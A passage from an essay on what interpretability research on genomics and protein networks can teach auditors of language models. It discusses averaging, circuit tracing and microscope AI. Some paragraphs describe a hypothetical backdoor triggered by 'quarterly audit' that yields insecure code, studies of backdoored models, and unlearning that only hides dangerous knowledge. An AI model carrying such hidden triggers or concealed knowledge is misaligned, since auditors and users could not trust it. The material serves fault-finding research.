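Averaging is a bigger problem. Imagine a model with a planted fault that makes it write insecure code whenever a coding request contains the phrase "quarterly audit". Only 10 of the thousand prompts are coding requests. The phrase raises the probability of insecure code by 0.9 in those 10 and by nothing in the other 990, so

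average effect = (10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.009

A biologist who wants to know what a motif typically does could reasonably ignore an effect that small. The auditor should sort the prompts by the size of the effect and read those with the largest effects first. Sorting won't help, though, if the thousand prompts include no code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work on neurons, notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to find unexpected and harmful behaviour, which makes the choice of prompts part of the problem.

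### Reporting every case

Genomics papers often show only a few successes, and interpretability papers on other networks have often done the same. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and says it was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw". Readers at the time would have judged the example differently if they had known how many circuits the two had examined.

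An auditor can object that one case is sometimes enough. If removing a feature stops a model from writing insecure code, she has found a fault, and the number of harmless features doesn't matter. This is right for showing that a fault exists. Showing that a model has none is much harder. If she inspects *n* features at random and finds no fault, then with 95% confidence the share of faulty features is below about

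3 / *n*

With 300 features that is 1%, so a dictionary of a million features could still contain 10,000 faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise a faulty feature.

### Biology as a test bed

Kendiukhov argues that people who like mechanistic interpretability should consider working on biological models instead of language models. The version of Geneformer he studied has 316 million parameters, few enough to analyse thoroughly. Better biological models could help medicine, and he considers them less dangerous than more capable general systems. Above all, researchers can check an apparent mechanism against CRISPR experiments and curated databases.

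What she can check is whether the mechanism exists in the cell. Outside evidence tests claims about biology, not claims about computation. Take the earlier example of motifs A and B, which always occur together in the genome although the cell responds only to A. An interpretability method examines a network and reports which motif the network uses:

| Method reports | Network uses | Result of an experiment in cells | Result of changing the network's input |
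|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Confirms the report | Confirms the report |
| A | B | Confirms the report | Refutes the report |
| B | B | Refutes the report | Confirms the report |

A team that used laboratory results to choose between methods would keep the one in the second row and reject the one in the third. The method it kept would show the biology even when the network had learned something else, so it would be unsuitable for finding the network's faults.

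Kendiukhov could answer that if a method repeatedly reveals facts about cells that nobody knew, and its only access to cells is through the network, then the network must contain those facts. This is a good argument, and it applies to BPNet's prediction about Sox2 and Nanog. But it shows only that the network contains the information, not how the network uses it. The argument is also weaker for methods that have biological assumptions built in, such as a preference for short motifs.

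Language models with planted behaviours match the auditor's problem more closely, because the known answer concerns the network itself. Shone and Dunlap used models that had gained backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger) and similar hidden traits through extra training. They compared each neuron before and after this training, and found that neurons help an auditor discover what the training had changed. Planted behaviours have the same limit as planted motifs, though, because knowing which behaviour someone planted doesn't reveal how the network produces it.

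Biology can contribute cases where the right answer is known in advance, such as the immune cells without GATA proteins that revealed a false footprint. Its inputs are also easier to test exhaustively, because a DNA base has only three alternatives while a word has tens of thousands. Genomics also has a record of how often convincing explanations turn out to be wrong about the world, which language-model research largely lacks. That record is a reason not to trust an explanation in any field just because it is plausible, although it doesn't measure how faithfully explanations describe the models themselves.

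### Practices that suit only the biologist

Biologists often keep the patterns that make sense and discard the rest. An auditor should start with the patterns a biologist would discard, and should also be suspicious when a model's behaviour has an obvious explanation. For example, Shone and Dunlap tested methods for "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead. A model that stops answering questions about hacking after unlearning may therefore still have that knowledge.

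Genomics researchers also average over retrained copies of a network, which is sensible when the goal is to learn biology. A pattern that only one copy relies on probably comes from its random seed, so a biologist loses little by dropping it. But a company releases a single network, so its quirks matter to an auditor. She may be able to spot them by studying how the released network differs from retrained copies, rather than averaging over them.

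A researcher who has to explain a particular AI system cannot switch to a network with cleaner explanations, as a biologist can by training with an attribution prior. In an extreme case that Cammarata describes, almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. With newer architectural changes, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. This result is useful for designing networks but doesn't help anyone explain the original. A developer can still make the switch by adopting the more readable design before release and auditing the network that users will get.

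### Neurons, learned features and the missing motif

Genomics researchers could largely ignore what happens inside their networks because they had the motif, a unit that a protein physically binds. Language-model researchers have no comparable unit, and they disagree about which parts of a network to study. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Much of the field turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders, but in autumn 2026 several researchers argued for returning to neurons.

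Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, neurons that seem to mix jobs mostly got that way as they grew during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

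Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as a single job. Genomics has a similar problem, since GATA1 and GATA2 bind similar motifs that could be counted as one or two. But a biologist can measure how strongly each protein binds each sequence, whereas no measurement outside the network can settle whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one concept.

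Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the 2023 observation, which was about the range of inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron can respond to many unrelated things across a million sentences and still contribute only one concept in any given sentence.

The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle to explaining a model than how clear each neuron is. When Tigges and colleagues disabled the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token (a word or piece of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,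 but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it is so much bigger. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, the explanation of a single token would still get longer as models grow.

Discarding the weak activations is also risky. The 2.9% is an average over text, so the change could be large in a few unusual passages, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

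Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis seems right. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network, whereas an autoencoder is a second network with its own errors. Genomics researchers never solved this problem, so their work doesn't settle which unit to use. Motifs are natural units of the cell, but they may not be natural units of a network trained on the cell's DNA.

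### Microscope AI

In AI safety, the idea of learning about the world by studying a trained network is known as "microscope AI". People would train a network to predict, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of building a system that acts. The usual source is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019). Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, then at OpenAI, but warns that his interpretation may not match what Olah believes. Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the idea, and Cammarata with the term.

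Genomics has long used networks in roughly this way. The clearest recent revival of the metaphor comes from a Georgia Tech group that calls the protein models it studies digital microscopes. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applies the group's method, ProtoMech, to the smallest version of ESM2, a protein language model. This version has six layers and 8 million parameters.

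Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, here the block of neurons in each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, the imitation of layer ℓ can use features from that layer and every earlier one:

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *W*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *W*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *W*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ) + *b*(ℓ)

Here *a*(1) is the list of active features in layer 1, and *W*(1→ℓ) translates them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training brings *ŷ*(ℓ) close to the real block's output. The team then looked for a circuit, a small set of features that could do a given task nearly as well as ESM2.

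| Task | ESM2 | All transcoder features | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising protein families (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The circuits used about 150 to 170 features on average, less than 1% of the total. They kept 79% and 74% of ESM2's performance, but the search stopped adding features once a circuit reached 70%, so these figures partly reflect the stopping rule. The circuits also don't explain attention. The team took the attention layers' outputs from the real ESM2 because imitating the whole model made errors build up.

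One circuit recognises protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. A feature in layer 1 responds to the amino acid arginine (R). It feeds a feature in layer 3 for HRD, a three-letter pattern in the part of the enzyme that carries out the reaction, and layer 5 has features for the site that binds ATP, the source of the phosphate. This biology was already known, and Tsui and colleagues state that they selected the examples partly because annotations were available. Recovering known biology may mean that the method works well, but it is not yet a discovery.

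The team also compared versions of GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Replacing the tryptophan at position 43 weakens the binding, and it also turned off two transcoder features that detect tryptophan. Any tryptophan detector would turn off, whether or not ESM2 has learned anything about binding. The weakening of a third feature, which detects contacts between water-repelling amino acids, is more informative.

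The team also forced circuit features to high values and used the result to design new protein variants. These scored higher than designs from transcoders without cross-layer connections in 71% of comparisons. But the scores came from another neural network trained on measurements of mutants, and nobody made the proteins. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins.

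On protein families where ESM2's F1 was below 0.5, the circuits did better than ESM2, averaging 0.43 against its 0.39. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the transcoder filters out noise. A biologist would welcome that, but it should worry an auditor, because if ESM2 misclassifies a protein and the circuit gets it right, the circuit can't explain the mistake.

A circuit that produces the same output as the network may still compute it through different steps. Suppose a network detects R in layer 1, uses R to detect HRD in layer 3, and uses HRD to detect a kinase in layer 5. A cross-layer transcoder could learn an early feature that writes "kinase" directly into layer 5. Its reconstruction would be just as good without the HRD step, and the training objective doesn't penalise the omission.

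### The model and not the world

In *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf doubt that interpreting models in this way will produce much science. They accept that researchers have found known biology in protein models, but point to disappointing results for Geneformer and scGPT. They conclude that interpretability research is about the model rather than the world, and that many models predict well without having learned the mechanisms researchers hope to find.

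The starkest example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a transformer trained to predict the next position of simulated planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the answer was the gravitational force. A model that had already learned something like Newton's laws should generalise well from a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the team searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data.

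In this test, Vafa and colleagues avoided examining the network's internals because doing so is difficult and may not reveal how a model behaves on new data. Their result is therefore evidence about what the model had learned, not about how well interpretability tools work.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances or forces. The team gave its own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these transformers computed depended on how much of the past they could use.

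With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With a short history, it represented forces. Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) − Δ*t*² × *GM* × *r*(*t*) / |*r*(*t*)|³

For a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, if the last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the formula gives the next as (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The ellipse gives the same answer. Both networks fit the orbits but only one computes the cause, as with the networks that use motif A or motif B. A faithful explanation of the network that fits ellipses doesn't include gravity, so no interpretability tool could find it there.

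Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training and can't simply extract it afterwards. They propose "mechanistic world models", which are built from reusable mechanisms, each made up of some variables and a rule for how they change. For example, the same gravity mechanism could apply to both planets and moons.

The planetary results support them, but the remedy worked in a field where the answer was known. Someone who knows Newton's laws has a good reason to shorten the history. In genomics, nobody knows in advance which constraint is right, so building in a preference for motifs, as attribution priors and ARGMINN do, risks imposing the wrong one. Extraction after training also sometimes works. BPNet wasn't trained to be easier to explain, yet its prediction about Sox2 and Nanog held up when the team edited the motifs in cells.

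Interpretability's focus on the model is not a limitation for an auditor, because the model is what she has to describe. For example, a network might predict orbits perfectly while applying a different law of gravity to each slice of the data. If she looked for Newton's law because it would make sense, and found something close enough to label "gravity", she would miss the reason the network fails at predicting forces.
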